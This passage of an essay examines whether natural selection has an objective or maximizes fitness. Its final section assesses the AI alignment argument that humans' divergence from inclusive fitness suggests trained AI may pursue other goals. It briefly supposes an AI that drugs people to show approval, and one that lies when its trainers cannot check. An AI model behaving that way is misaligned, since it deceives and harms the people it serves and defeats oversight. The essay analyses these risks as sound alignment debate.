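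If somebody moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, state Q becomes correct when a quarter-balboa triggers it and mistaken when a US quarter does, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Q has no real meaning apart from the job the machine is doing, and there may be no exact moment when its meaning changed.

Dennett thinks the same is true of frogs and people. The meaning of our inner states depends on the jobs they do for us as products of natural selection, and he sees no need for any deeper meaning. When the job is indeterminate, so is the meaning, and he doesn't regard this as a problem.

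The machine's owner can tell us which coins it is supposed to accept, but the frog has no owner or designer who could tell us what it is supposed to catch. Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's signal is indeterminate, but he compares this to the ordinary vagueness of a word like "bald" and argues that human beliefs and desires needn't be indeterminate as a result. This seems plausible, because a person can think separately about flies, food and dark specks, and can choose between them when they are not the same thing.

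### What is a sweet tooth for?

Most people like sweet things. A simple evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to eat ripe fruit and honey. The sugar in these foods provided calories, which made our ancestors more likely to survive and pass on their genes. We might say that evolution gave us this taste so that we would get sugar, get calories, survive or spread our genes.

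Sober's distinction rules out some other answers. Eating honey gave our ancestors sticky fingers, but this didn't help them, so there was no selection for sticky fingers. The distinction doesn't rule out any of the four original answers, because they lie on one causal chain. Our ancestors benefited from sugar because it gave them calories, and from calories because these kept them alive. As Garson notes, the selected-effect theory allows a trait to have several functions, so a supporter could accept all four.

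The answers differ about what counts as failure. A diet soda tastes sweet but contains almost no calories. If a sweet taste means "calories", as Millikan's approach suggests, the taste misrepresents the soda. On an approach like Neander's, the taste may represent only the chemical property that our taste receptors respond to, which the soda does have. A sugary drink provides both sugar and calories, but it may make survival less likely for someone who already eats too much, so it could still count as a failure if the standard is survival.

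Papineau has suggested a way to choose, at least for desires. A desire's content is its *specific* function, which is roughly the most immediate effect needed to explain what the desire contributes to the whole organism. A desire for food is then about getting food, not about absorbing nutrients or having children. A sweet tooth is for eating sweet things, or perhaps for getting sugar. It is controversial whether the proposal always picks out exactly one effect, but its motivation is sensible. Hearts, eyes and stripes also ultimately contribute to survival and gene copying, so citing those effects doesn't explain what a sweet tooth in particular is for.

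Past selection gives no reason to treat spreading genes as the real objective of a sweet tooth, rather than one of the earlier effects that led to it. Nor does it show that anyone who wants a peach has an inner state that represents genes. Learning complicates the question further, because rewards may give a person's desires functions that natural selection never gave them.

### Does natural selection represent anything?

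An intention requires something that represents the intended outcome. Humans have been able to represent the spread of their genes at least since they learned about genes. The question is whether anything in natural selection represented that outcome before humans did.

Genes are the obvious candidates, and biologists often write about what genes "want". Fodor objects that genes don't care about anything. A teleosemantic theorist might reply that representing doesn't require caring, and that a gene could represent the protein that a cell uses it to build. Even if so, a gene for hemoglobin would represent hemoglobin rather than the goal of having more descendants, and cells don't consult a representation of that goal when they read the gene.

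A population can carry information about its environment. If dark moths survive better on sooty trees, the proportion of dark moths will tend to rise where there is more soot, so we could use that proportion to estimate how sooty the trees are. If the air suddenly became clean, most of the moths would still be dark for a while, and our estimate would be wrong.

But the *population* wouldn't have misrepresented anything, because the proportion of dark moths doesn't have the function of matching the trees. In Millikan's theory, a representation also needs a consumer, and nothing in the population uses the proportion to guide what it does. Birds don't use it either, since they respond to the individual moths they see. Even if the proportion did represent something, it would represent how sooty the trees have been, not a future state that is the goal of selection.

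Fodor also notes that intentions can fail. The grandmother might want valuable zinnias but keep the wrong ones by mistake. Natural selection can't fail in this way. If light moths start to leave more offspring because they are light, then there is selection for being light, and there was no earlier plan for dark moths to spoil.

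## Does natural selection maximize fitness?

If evolution has an objective, fitness is the obvious candidate. Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximizes it, and some textbooks treat this as a basic premise of the study of animal behavior. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Even if selection does maximize fitness, fitness may not be evolution's objective, because a marble in a bowl minimizes its height without aiming at the bottom. But if selection often lowers fitness, there is little reason to call higher fitness its aim.

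### Four claims about maximization

The two groups sometimes have different claims in mind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four such claims in *Fitness maximization*. Some describe where evolution stops, and others describe the direction it moves before then. Some concern the average fitness of a population, and others concern whether each organism has the best traits available to it.

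| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a peak | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of individuals | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest traits available | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

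The claims about mean fitness go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured selection as pushing a population uphill on a landscape where height represents mean fitness, until it reached a peak, though perhaps not the highest one. The claims about individuals resemble models in economics that treat people and firms as choosing the best option open to them. Birch argues that none of the four claims implies any of the others. For example, selection might always increase a population's mean fitness but stop before the population reaches a peak.

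Wright's picture is correct in a simple case. Suppose a gene has two versions, or *alleles*, and q is the frequency of one of them. If mating is random, each genotype has a constant fitness, and genotypes differ only in survival, then q changes in each generation by

q(1 − q)/(2w̄) × dw̄/dq,

where w̄ is mean fitness. The fraction is positive as long as both alleles are present, so q moves in whichever direction raises mean fitness. Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives this formula and points out how restrictive its assumptions are. In 1964, for instance, P. A. P. Moran described a model with two genes in which selection lowers mean fitness and evolution stops far from any peak. Sexual reproduction is the cause of the trouble. Offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may harm a child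 that has it alongside different ones.

### How selection can lower everyone's fitness

Mean fitness is even less likely to rise when an animal's success depends on what others do. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects, as its parent did. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each animal does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

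If a share x of the animals cooperate, a cooperator has 3x offspring on average and a defector has 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. A defector therefore always averages 1 + x more offspring than a cooperator. The population mean is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x), which simplifies to 1 + 3x − x².

| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
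| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Selection alone reduces cooperators from 99% of the population to less than 1% in 13 generations, and mean fitness drops from about 3 to about 1 as a result. Switching to inclusive fitness makes no difference, because animals that pair up at random are no more closely related to their partners than to anyone else.

Both claims about mean fitness are false here, but the claims about individuals are closer to the truth. Once everyone defects, an animal that switched to cooperating would have no offspring instead of one. Each animal is doing the best it can *given what the others are doing*, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In this sense every animal maximizes its fitness, although each has a third as many offspring as it would if they all cooperated.

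It is not rare for fitness to depend on how common each type is. Bourrat cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed disease, predation, competition for resources and variation in behavior as common sources of this kind of selection.

### How the best genotype can stay rare

The claims about individuals run into trouble with sickle-cell anemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against malaria, and people with two copies have the disease. Suppose that, in a place with a lot of malaria, fitness is 0.9 for people with no copies, 1 for people with one and 0.2 for people with two. If q is the frequency of the sickle-cell allele and mating is random, mean fitness is

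0.9(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + 0.2q² = 0.9 + 0.2q − 0.9q².

Average fitness is highest when the allele's frequency, q, is 1/9, or about 11%, and selection keeps it there. If the allele becomes more common, too many copies end up in people who have two, so it declines. If it becomes rarer, nearly every copy is in someone it protects, so it spreads again.

Mean fitness peaks at about 0.91 when the sickle-cell allele has a frequency of 11%. Even then, most people don't have the fittest genotype. About 20% (2 × 1/9 × 8/9) are born with it, 79% have no protection from malaria, and about 1% have sickle-cell anemia.

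Selection can even make the best genotype rarer. If the allele starts at 50%, half of all babies have exactly one copy, the best genotype, and mean fitness is 0.775. As selection brings the allele down to 11%, mean fitness rises to 0.91, but the share of babies with the best genotype falls to 20%. Whether this is progress or failure depends on whether one thinks selection aims at high mean fitness or at giving each person the best genotype.

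The biologist Peter Hammerstein replies with what he calls the "streetcar theory". A population may make several temporary stops that depend on the details of its genetics, but it also has a final stop, where no new mutation could do better. The sickle-cell equilibrium is only temporary, because a mutation that protected people from malaria without causing anemia would spread. Hammerstein argues that the final stop is always a Nash equilibrium.

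This lets us keep one of the four claims, the one about individuals' fitness at the point where evolution stops, if we take it to be about the very long run. It doesn't show that populations ever reach that point, which requires the right mutations to occur and the environment to stay the same long enough for them to spread. Birch also points out that, under the theory, selection often can't maximize fitness without mutation.

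### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In the prisoner's dilemma, mean fitness falls even though the animals vary genetically in fitness. Yet people who think selection raises mean fitness have often appealed to Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which he stated as the rate of increase in fitness being equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance can't be negative, so this seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, W. D. Hamilton relied on this idea when he proposed that selection maximizes inclusive fitness.

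In 1972, George Price worked out that Fisher's theorem is about only part of the change in mean fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains it for one gene. We can write the fitness of a genotype as the sum of a contribution from each of its two alleles, plus an error:

W_ij = β_i + β_j + ε.

The βs minimize the squared errors across the population. Fisher called them the *average effects* of the alleles. The variance of the predicted values, β_i + β_j, is the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, σ²_A. Mean fitness W̄ is 2ΣP_iβ_i, where P_i is the frequency of allele i.

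Both the frequencies and the average effects may be different in the next generation. Fisher's theorem covers only the change in frequencies. With P′_i for an allele's new frequency, it is

2Σ(P′_i − P_i)β_i = σ²_A / W̄.

The left side is how much mean fitness would change if allele frequencies changed as they actually do but each allele kept its old average effect. Fisher's own version treats time as continuous and doesn't divide by mean fitness.

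We can check this on the prisoner's dilemma, where each animal has one allele for its strategy, which removes the 2 from the formula. If half the animals cooperate, cooperators have 1.5 offspring each, defectors have 3, and the mean is 2.25. Each animal's number of offspring differs from the mean by 0.75, so the variance is 0.75², or 0.5625. Dividing that by the mean gives a predicted increase of 0.25.

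In the next generation, a third of the animals are cooperators. If the two strategies still produced 1.5 and 3 offspring, the mean would indeed rise by 0.25, to 2.5. But there are now fewer cooperators to meet, so cooperators have only 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, and the actual mean falls by 0.36, to 1.89. Mean fitness can therefore fall even though the theorem is true.

### Is Fisher's partial change the effect of selection?

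Biologists still disagree about whether the part of the change in fitness that Fisher isolated is the part due to natural selection. If it is, selection always pushes fitness upwards, even if something else pushes it down harder.

Birch thinks that when selection makes cooperators rarer, and this lowers everyone's fitness, the loss is also an effect of selection. Okasha has suggested that the quantity in Fisher's theorem is the change in mean fitness due to selection *in a constant environment*, where an allele's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that in the cases that matter, selection can't act without changing that environment. If so, Okasha's suggestion amounts to the claim that selection raises mean fitness when nothing prevents it.

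Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher. Natural selection has no foresight, so Grafen thinks we should measure it by the fitness differences that exist now and leave out later changes in fitness. He adds that the total change in mean fitness can be a very poor guide to the effect of selection. Suppose crowding keeps a population at a constant size. Mean fitness, measured as growth, is then the same every year, even while better variants replace worse ones. In one of Grafen's simulations, changes in gene frequency add 0.01143 to mean fitness in the first year. The reshuffling of alleles into new pairs subtracts 0.00407 and crowding subtracts 0.00736, so the total change is zero.

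This is a good reason to calculate Fisher's quantity, but selection still causes the loss in the prisoner's dilemma. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, also finds that the quantity leaves out the gains in mean fitness that selection can produce by keeping individuals close to the best value of a trait, such as an ideal body size.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's approach with isolating the force of gravity from a falling body's actual path, which also depends on friction and the body's starting point. He sees no prospect of the two sides agreeing and recommends understanding both. The comparison seems fair to Fisher, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to give evolution an objective. Gravity pulls down on a ball even while it is rising, and we don't conclude that gravity has the objective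 of getting the ball to the ground.

Using the theorem for this purpose has a further problem. Variance can't be negative, so Fisher's quantity can't be either, even in a population that is dying out. If raising this quantity were selection's objective, the standard would be a weak one, because selection could never lower the quantity and would at worst leave it unchanged when there was no variation to act on.

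### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project is about individuals instead of averages. It connects two kinds of mathematics. One is the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p)/w̄.

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, and p is something it inherits, such as how many copies of a gene it has. The average of p rises if individuals with more of it tend to have more offspring. The other kind of mathematics comes from economics and consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity that the best strategy maximizes.

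Grafen proves four links between them:

- If every organism has the best available strategy, selection has nothing to work on, and no available strategy would spread if it appeared.
- If all organisms do equally badly, selection has nothing to work on, but a better strategy would spread if it appeared.
- If some organisms do better than others, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with how well they do.
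- If selection has nothing to work on and no available strategy would spread, every organism has the best strategy.

The original proofs left out social behavior, but in 2006 Grafen extended them to cover it by making inclusive fitness the quantity that organisms maximize. The proofs still assume no mutation and, for the most part, that fitness doesn't depend on how common a strategy is.

Grafen takes the links to show that we should generally expect something close to fitness maximization. Birch accepts the proofs but rejects this conclusion, because a population where selection "has nothing to work on" in Grafen's sense needn't be at a stable equilibrium. In the sickle-cell example, the allele's frequency stays at 11% and returns there after a small disturbance. But people still differ in fitness, so a hypothetical gene for malaria resistance could spread, and Grafen's conditions for an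 equilibrium aren't met.

Now suppose that everyone has exactly one copy of the allele. They all have the best genotype, so the population does meet Grafen's conditions. But a quarter of their children will have no copies and a quarter will have two, so mean fitness will drop from 1 to 0.775 in one generation. The conditions therefore include this state, which can't last, and exclude one that can. Grafen has discussed such cases, and admits that the way the links handle them seems to contain "an element of evasion".

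In *Fitness maximization*, Birch also considers a more sympathetic interpretation, on which Grafen has found a special kind of equilibrium where organisms do maximize fitness. Even then, it is an open question whether evolution tends to reach that equilibrium.

Ecologists don't need to know whether natural selection maximizes fitness. Birch suggests that they treat fitness maximization as a bet. They can assume that an animal behaves as if it were maximizing its fitness, work out what it would do, and test that prediction. This approach has produced many plausible hypotheses, but we can't know in advance that it will work for a particular trait, because that depends on the genetics.

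### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks theory doesn't guarantee that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to show case by case that a trait is well adapted. Showing this can justify treating an organism as an agent, but not selection itself.

Veit (2021) reports in *Agential thinking* that Okasha wants biologists to stop describing selection as an agent because this encourages people to think it leads to ever-higher fitness and perfect organisms, even though everyone knows it has no beliefs or desires. Someone who believed this would expect cooperators to win the prisoner's dilemma.

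Okasha also argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. Some male fruit flies carry genes that kill sperm without those genes, so nearly all of their offspring inherit them, instead of the usual half. It would be a mistake to ask what a fly gains by destroying its own sperm, because the trait spreads by benefiting some of the fly's genes at the expense of others.

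A parasite can cause the same kind of confusion. An ant infected with a lancet fluke climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws onto it, where a grazing sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep to reproduce, but it looks like suicide if we treat the ant as the agent.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose can't be all-or-nothing. A strict requirement would disqualify any organism with even one gene that spreads at the expense of the rest, and perhaps every organism, from being an agent. Human beings have conflicting motives and are still agents. Wilson also thinks we could keep treating the organism as an agent in the difficult cases. For example, in some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes, which are normally inherited only from the mother, stop the plant from making pollen. Okasha says that this male sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the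 plant, but Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant *tolerates* it.

Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, but his description of the plant as tolerating sterility doesn't explain why the genes responsible are in the mitochondria. Looking at what benefits the genes does explain it. Pollen doesn't normally pass on mitochondrial genes, so they lose nothing when the plant stops making it.

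Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks Okasha worries too much about whether organisms really are like agents. All models contain fictions, such as perfectly straight lines, and biologists should judge the idea of an agent by the predictions it helps them make. To work out the best value of a trait, they need to know which agent the trait is for and what that agent's goal is. Gardner thinks Fisher's theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal, or inclusive fitness if relatives interact. He thinks this is why the theorem matters, rather than because it predicts perfect adaptation. A group can be an agent only if there is little or no selection within it, as in a group of clones. The animals in the prisoner's dilemma therefore don't form an agent, even though they would all benefit from cooperating.

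This is a reasonable defense of treating organisms as agents, but it doesn't support treating selection as one. It also implies nothing about what an animal or a person wants, since biologists can model a plant as maximizing its fitness too.

Veit doubts that thinking in terms of agents is as harmless as Gardner suggests, because people find it hard to stop. In a 1944 experiment, adults who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving described the shapes as having intentions. This result would fit Okasha's suspicion that we project goals onto nature. Biologists may therefore overestimate how much they learn from asking what an organism or a gene is "trying" to do.

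Veit's best example is a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a glass of broth, some of the cells produce a glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other cells, which biologists call "cheats", then appear and use the oxygen without making glue. The mat collapses as they multiply. But Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found in 2014 that groups achieved higher fitness when the cheats were part of their life cycle than when the experimenters removed them. Cheats can leave the mat and start new ones, rather like seeds. Veit argues that calling them cheats made this possibility harder to see, and the biologist Corina Tarnita recommends the terms "producers" and "non-producers".

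The example shows that a loaded word can mislead researchers. It is weaker evidence against talk of agents in general, because someone who thought of the whole mat as an agent might well have wondered how it reproduced. Veit acknowledges that it is hard to say in advance when thinking in terms of agents will help.

### Looking for something else that selection maximizes

Some researchers are still trying to restore a general link between selection and adaptation. Bourrat thinks the problem comes from looking at one local population at a time. He imagines a "global" population of infinitely many local ones that rarely interact. An allele's average fitness across all of them depends much less on the mix of types in any one place than its local fitness does. If this average is nearly constant, selection at the global level will raise mean fitness, and Bourrat thinks we should explain complex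 adaptations at that level.

This could work if the local populations offer a wide and lasting range of conditions. But if animals everywhere are in the same prisoner's dilemma, defectors will take over every local population, and mean fitness will fall globally as well. So whether natural selection maximizes fitness still depends on the particular case.

Others have looked for a different quantity. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) proposes one whose expected value doesn't fall when selection is weak. In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt and Grandison (2025) argue that in the long run selection maximizes the *mutual information* between a population and its environment, or how much you can learn about the make-up of one from the other. For a rough idea of why, suppose that 70% of years are dry and that only seeds suited to the year's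 weather survive. A plant lineage that prepares 70% of its seeds for drought will eventually outgrow one that prepares half.

If Bettencourt and Grandison are right, selection maximizes a statistical match between a population and its surroundings, which is quite far from what people usually mean when they say that evolution wants organisms to reproduce. Maximizing this match would not show that selection has an objective, either. Fisher compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, and hardly anyone thinks that a gas spreading through a room is trying to increase its entropy.

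## Was inclusive fitness the objective evolution set for humans?

AI alignment researchers often cite human beings as evidence that a system can end up pursuing something other than what its training favored. The argument has three steps:

1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans don't try to maximize their inclusive fitness. Many use contraception, for example.
3. So if people train an AI system for some outcome, the system won't necessarily pursue that outcome.

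The argument only needs its first step to mean that fitness was the criterion of selection. If the step means that selection made humans as fit as they could be, it is false, because selection doesn't reliably maximize fitness. Some people also draw the stronger conclusion that a trained system will almost certainly pursue something other than its training objective, and much of the dispute is about whether the human case supports that conclusion.

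### How the argument developed

In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why evolution gave humans any motive besides inclusive fitness. Part of the answer is that inclusive fitness is a difficult concept. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and inclusive fitness depends on shared variation within a population, not just the number of shared genes. That is why your sister counts as one-half related to you, even though chimpanzees share 95% of your genes. Our ancestors could feel hunger, but they couldn't have wanted something they had no way of thinking about.

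Hubinger and colleagues add that humans can do things without any precedent in their evolution. A plant only carries out responses that selection has already tested, whereas people search for ways to get what they want, and have built computers. Such behavior may be bad for fitness, so Hubinger and colleagues treat humans as, to some extent, proof that a product of selection can depart from selection's criterion.

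In 2022, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made more alarming versions of the argument. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* points out that humans stopped serving fitness only long after they took up farming, when contraception and many other technologies arrived faster than selection could respond. Soares predicted a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behavior doesn't. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between two people who disagree about the argument, quotes the central passage, according to which apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and can't reason about how either affects their genes. Humans can, but they don't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they have invented condoms.

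Soares, writing as So8res, also proposed some thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that was better at calculating where to live. Or suppose you could die now and have your atoms rebuilt into something that did nothing but spread your genes. A person who cared only about inclusive fitness would accept both offers, but hardly anyone would.

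Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies more on examples about food. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that selection gave people a liking for sugar rather than a desire for calories, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI system that learned to make people express approval might discover it could drug them into expressing happiness. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that better technology turned a small difference between what we pursued and what was good for us into a big one, and gave Oreos and Doritos as examples.

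The book concludes that AI developers will almost certainly fail to give their systems motives that remain, outside training, good for people. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the premise more modestly, as the claim that a mind's evolution or training tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. That premise alone doesn't show that a system will want something terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that only a tiny share of possible motives would be good for us.

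### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Critics of the first step think it confuses what selection favors with a measure of how strongly selection favors it. Suppose you keep 100 moths and like the light ones best, and a single gene with a light allele and a dark allele affects their color. You let all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate moths and 8 of the 16 dark ones. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

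| | Light allele | Dark allele |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in the original 100 moths | 120 | 80 |
| Passed on by 36 light moths | 3,600 | 0 |
| Passed on by 36 intermediate moths | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Passed on by 8 dark moths | 0 | 800 |
| Total passed on | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies passed on per original copy) | 45 | 32.5 |

The light allele's share goes up from 60% to 67.5%. If you continue, the moths' mean fitness will rise too, because more of them will be moths you allow to breed. But you are optimizing them for lightness, and it would be strange to say you are optimizing them for fitness. The numbers 45 and 32.5 only measure the advantage you give to the light allele. If you preferred dark moths, the dark allele would be fitter. The arithmetic would be the same if birds were eating some of the moths and nobody was breeding them.

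On this view, natural selection favors particular traits, and which ones it favors keeps changing. For example, some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote. Making both is worth the energy while these bacteria are rare, because the toxin kills their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin is useless, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin around, the antidote becomes a waste of energy too. When most of the bacteria have lost it, making both is an advantage again.

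The critics contrast this with training an AI system to classify pictures, where the programmers reward the same thing throughout. They also point out that humans still have the particular motives that selection favored. For example, most people care about their children a great deal. So if the analogy with evolution suggests anything, it suggests that an AI system will keep the motives that its training favored.

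This objection depends on treating the birds like the breeder, but a breeder could choose a color by flipping a coin and then decide which moths breed. In the wild, the favored color depended on the color of the tree trunks. Selection favored light moths on clean trees and dark moths on sooty ones for the same reason, which is that they were more likely to survive and reproduce. That shared reason explains the changes better than a list of the colors does.

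Whether the target changes also depends on how we describe it. If a species moves from a cold place to a warm one, we can say selection favored long fur and then short fur. We can also say it always favored "long fur if it's cold, short fur if it's warm". Some animals have evolved to follow a rule like this. If we kept adding conditions, the rule would eventually describe how to be fit in any environment. No animal could follow the whole rule, because its brain would need too much energy and it would lose abilities it rarely used.

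AI training doesn't always favor the same behavior, either. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, trained partly by playing against versions of itself. A trick that worked against weak versions would have stopped earning rewards once its opponents learned to counter it. The critics reply that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, while the bacteria are more like a program rewarded at first for winning and later for losing. But making a toxin is more like a tactic than like winning, because selection favors the bacteria that leave more descendants at every stage of the cycle.

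Evolution still differs from AlphaGo's training, because the rules of Go determine who has won. If a bug had rewarded AlphaGo for losing, its programmers could have recognized the mistake. Selection can't make this kind of mistake. It is therefore misleading to call fitness the objective of evolution, but this barely weakens the argument from evolution, which only requires some consistent reason why certain motives spread.

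### Contraception and family size

The usual example for the second step is contraception. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, which led to children until contraception let people have sex without conceiving.

This can't be quite right, because babies need years of care, so people who wanted sex but had no interest in children would have left few descendants. People also limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey by the anthropologist David Lancy, describes the Ache of Paraguay, foragers who killed about a fifth of their children because moving through dangerous forest made it so hard to look after them. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

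Family size also depends on how useful children are. Foragers' children can't support themselves until well into their teens, so foragers prefer to have fewer. Children in farming societies can work from a young age, and families there are much larger. Robin Hanson has suggested that as people become richer, they return to forager-like ways. If so, our evolved preferences may still be working and producing small families in modern conditions.

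This is good evidence that people have always weighed children against other things, even before contraception. It doesn't show that small families are good for fitness today. A forager who abandons a baby she can't carry may save the older child she is already carrying, and so leave more descendants. A wealthy couple with two children could usually raise several more. The same preferences can therefore increase fitness among foragers but reduce it among wealthy couples, which is the kind of change the argument from evolution is about.

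Few men are very interested in donating sperm, even though it is an easy way to have many more children. This is better evidence for the second step than contraception is. The dialogue in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes a reply that some men go to great lengths to donate sperm, and that a few have even committed serious crimes to father more children. These men may want to spread their genes, but if most men did, clinics would have far more volunteers than they could accept.

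Some critics accept that old motives can have new effects, but deny that this makes a drastic change in behavior likely. They point out that people made art in caves and still make art now. Defenders of the argument reply that some motives are much less specific than the motive to make art. For most of history, nobody tried to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. Within a few generations, people worked out how to manufacture vaccines, set up international organizations and eliminated smallpox. Old motives, namely curiosity, compassion and the fear of death, were enough to produce this change.

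Eliminating smallpox is a convincing example of how old motives can lead to behavior that would have been very hard to predict. But it also saved many children's lives, so it was a success by the standard of fitness. New behavior can depart from a selection criterion or serve it much better than before, and this example doesn't show which is more likely.

### Is humanity a success?

Jacob Cannell, one of the two people in that dialogue, thinks the human case should make us *more* optimistic. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans have done over 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other civilizations whose builders had died out, but Cannell knows of none.

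The other participant, who writes as TekhneMakre, objects that selection within a species favors genes for increasing their *share* of the gene pool, not for being numerous. As with the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others have can spread even if it leaves everyone in the species with fewer than before, and even if the species dies out as a result.

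Cannell replies that the details don't matter, because humans are a success by any reasonable measure. But if the measure is a gene's share of the human gene pool, humanity as a whole can't be a success or a failure, because the shares always add up to 100%. Selection also takes place between species, where population size is more relevant. TekhneMakre answers that selection between species did much less to shape humans than selection within the species.

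They also disagree about what population growth shows. TekhneMakre thinks that people developed technology for their own reasons, that the larger population is a side effect that may not last, and that we should judge what people want by what they do when they are free to choose. Cannell thinks it is circular to count future failures as evidence, and that a person who decides not to have children is no different, in evolutionary terms, from one who dies young. That comparison may hold for how many descendants people leave, but it doesn't hold for what they want, and Cannell accepts that human brains pursue a complicated substitute for fitness.

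Humans matter to the argument because they are the only example we have of a mind that can understand the criterion that shaped it and still not adopt it as a goal. Another doubt is whether we should judge evolution by humans at all, since bacteria and trees far exceed us in number and mass, and they don't fail to pursue fitness in any interesting sense because they don't pursue anything. But the argument requires only one such mind, so humans don't have to be evolution's most important product.

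Katja Grace goes further than Cannell in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023). She suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favors whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Humanity is doing "staggeringly well" by this standard because it has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. A marble at the bottom of a bowl would also do well, which suggests the standard is too broad to be anyone's objective.

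A comment on Grace's essay explains why nothing that has happened yet can settle what the standard is. The history of evolution so far is what we would expect from a process that favored copies of DNA, copies of DNA including simulated ones, copies of anything that works like DNA, or the survival of things in general. If people someday upload their minds to computers, they will score very highly on some of these measures and zero on others.

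This also affects one of Soares's thought experiments, in which your children replace their bodies with silicon. You would probably still love them, which Soares takes to show that you don't care about genomes. But some critics think evolution's criterion isn't the number of copies of a molecule. If it were, an animal could raise its fitness by filling its cells with spare DNA, which would take very few resources. Selection favors inherited traits that appear in new individuals. If your silicon children inherited your traits and passed them on, you might have cared about something quite close to the criterion all along.

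### Does the human case add any evidence?

A simpler argument doesn't mention evolution. Many different motives could lead to the behavior that training rewards, as with the agent that learned to solve mazes with red doors, so we can't tell from training alone what a system will do elsewhere. For example, an AI system that always gives truthful answers when its trainers can check them might lie when they can't.

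If you already accept this, it isn't clear that the human case should make you more worried. It might be worse if humans *did* care only about inclusive fitness, since we would then know that selection can produce minds that would sacrifice everything else to a single goal. We could also look at other human motives, such as the aversion to killing. Random violence was often bad for our ancestors, because other people might kill them or drive them out. But violence sometimes helped them, and by some high estimates there was about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today still have a strong aversion to killing, even though they live very differently. The aversion sometimes fails, and it seems weaker with unfamiliar methods, such as a drone strike instead of a rock. This is a mildly encouraging example of a motive lasting in new conditions, though AI training is so different that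 it may not tell us much.

Will MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists some differences between AI training and natural selection. AI developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones they design to make it misbehave. They can adjust its behavior in much finer detail than selection can, examine its internal workings to some extent, and train it not to seek power. Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison. He thinks that humans bred to be friendly and obedient might well have stayed that way in the modern world.

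Defenders of the book reply that it doesn't rely on the analogy alone. It also argues that some problems are hard to notice and fix, and that others appear only after a system has thought for a long time or built new systems. They add that a breeder can't test how an animal would behave with vastly more power than it has ever had. These points are reasonable, but they support the stronger conclusion with claims about AI. Human evolution can illustrate those claims, but we can't use it to judge how well developers' tests will work.

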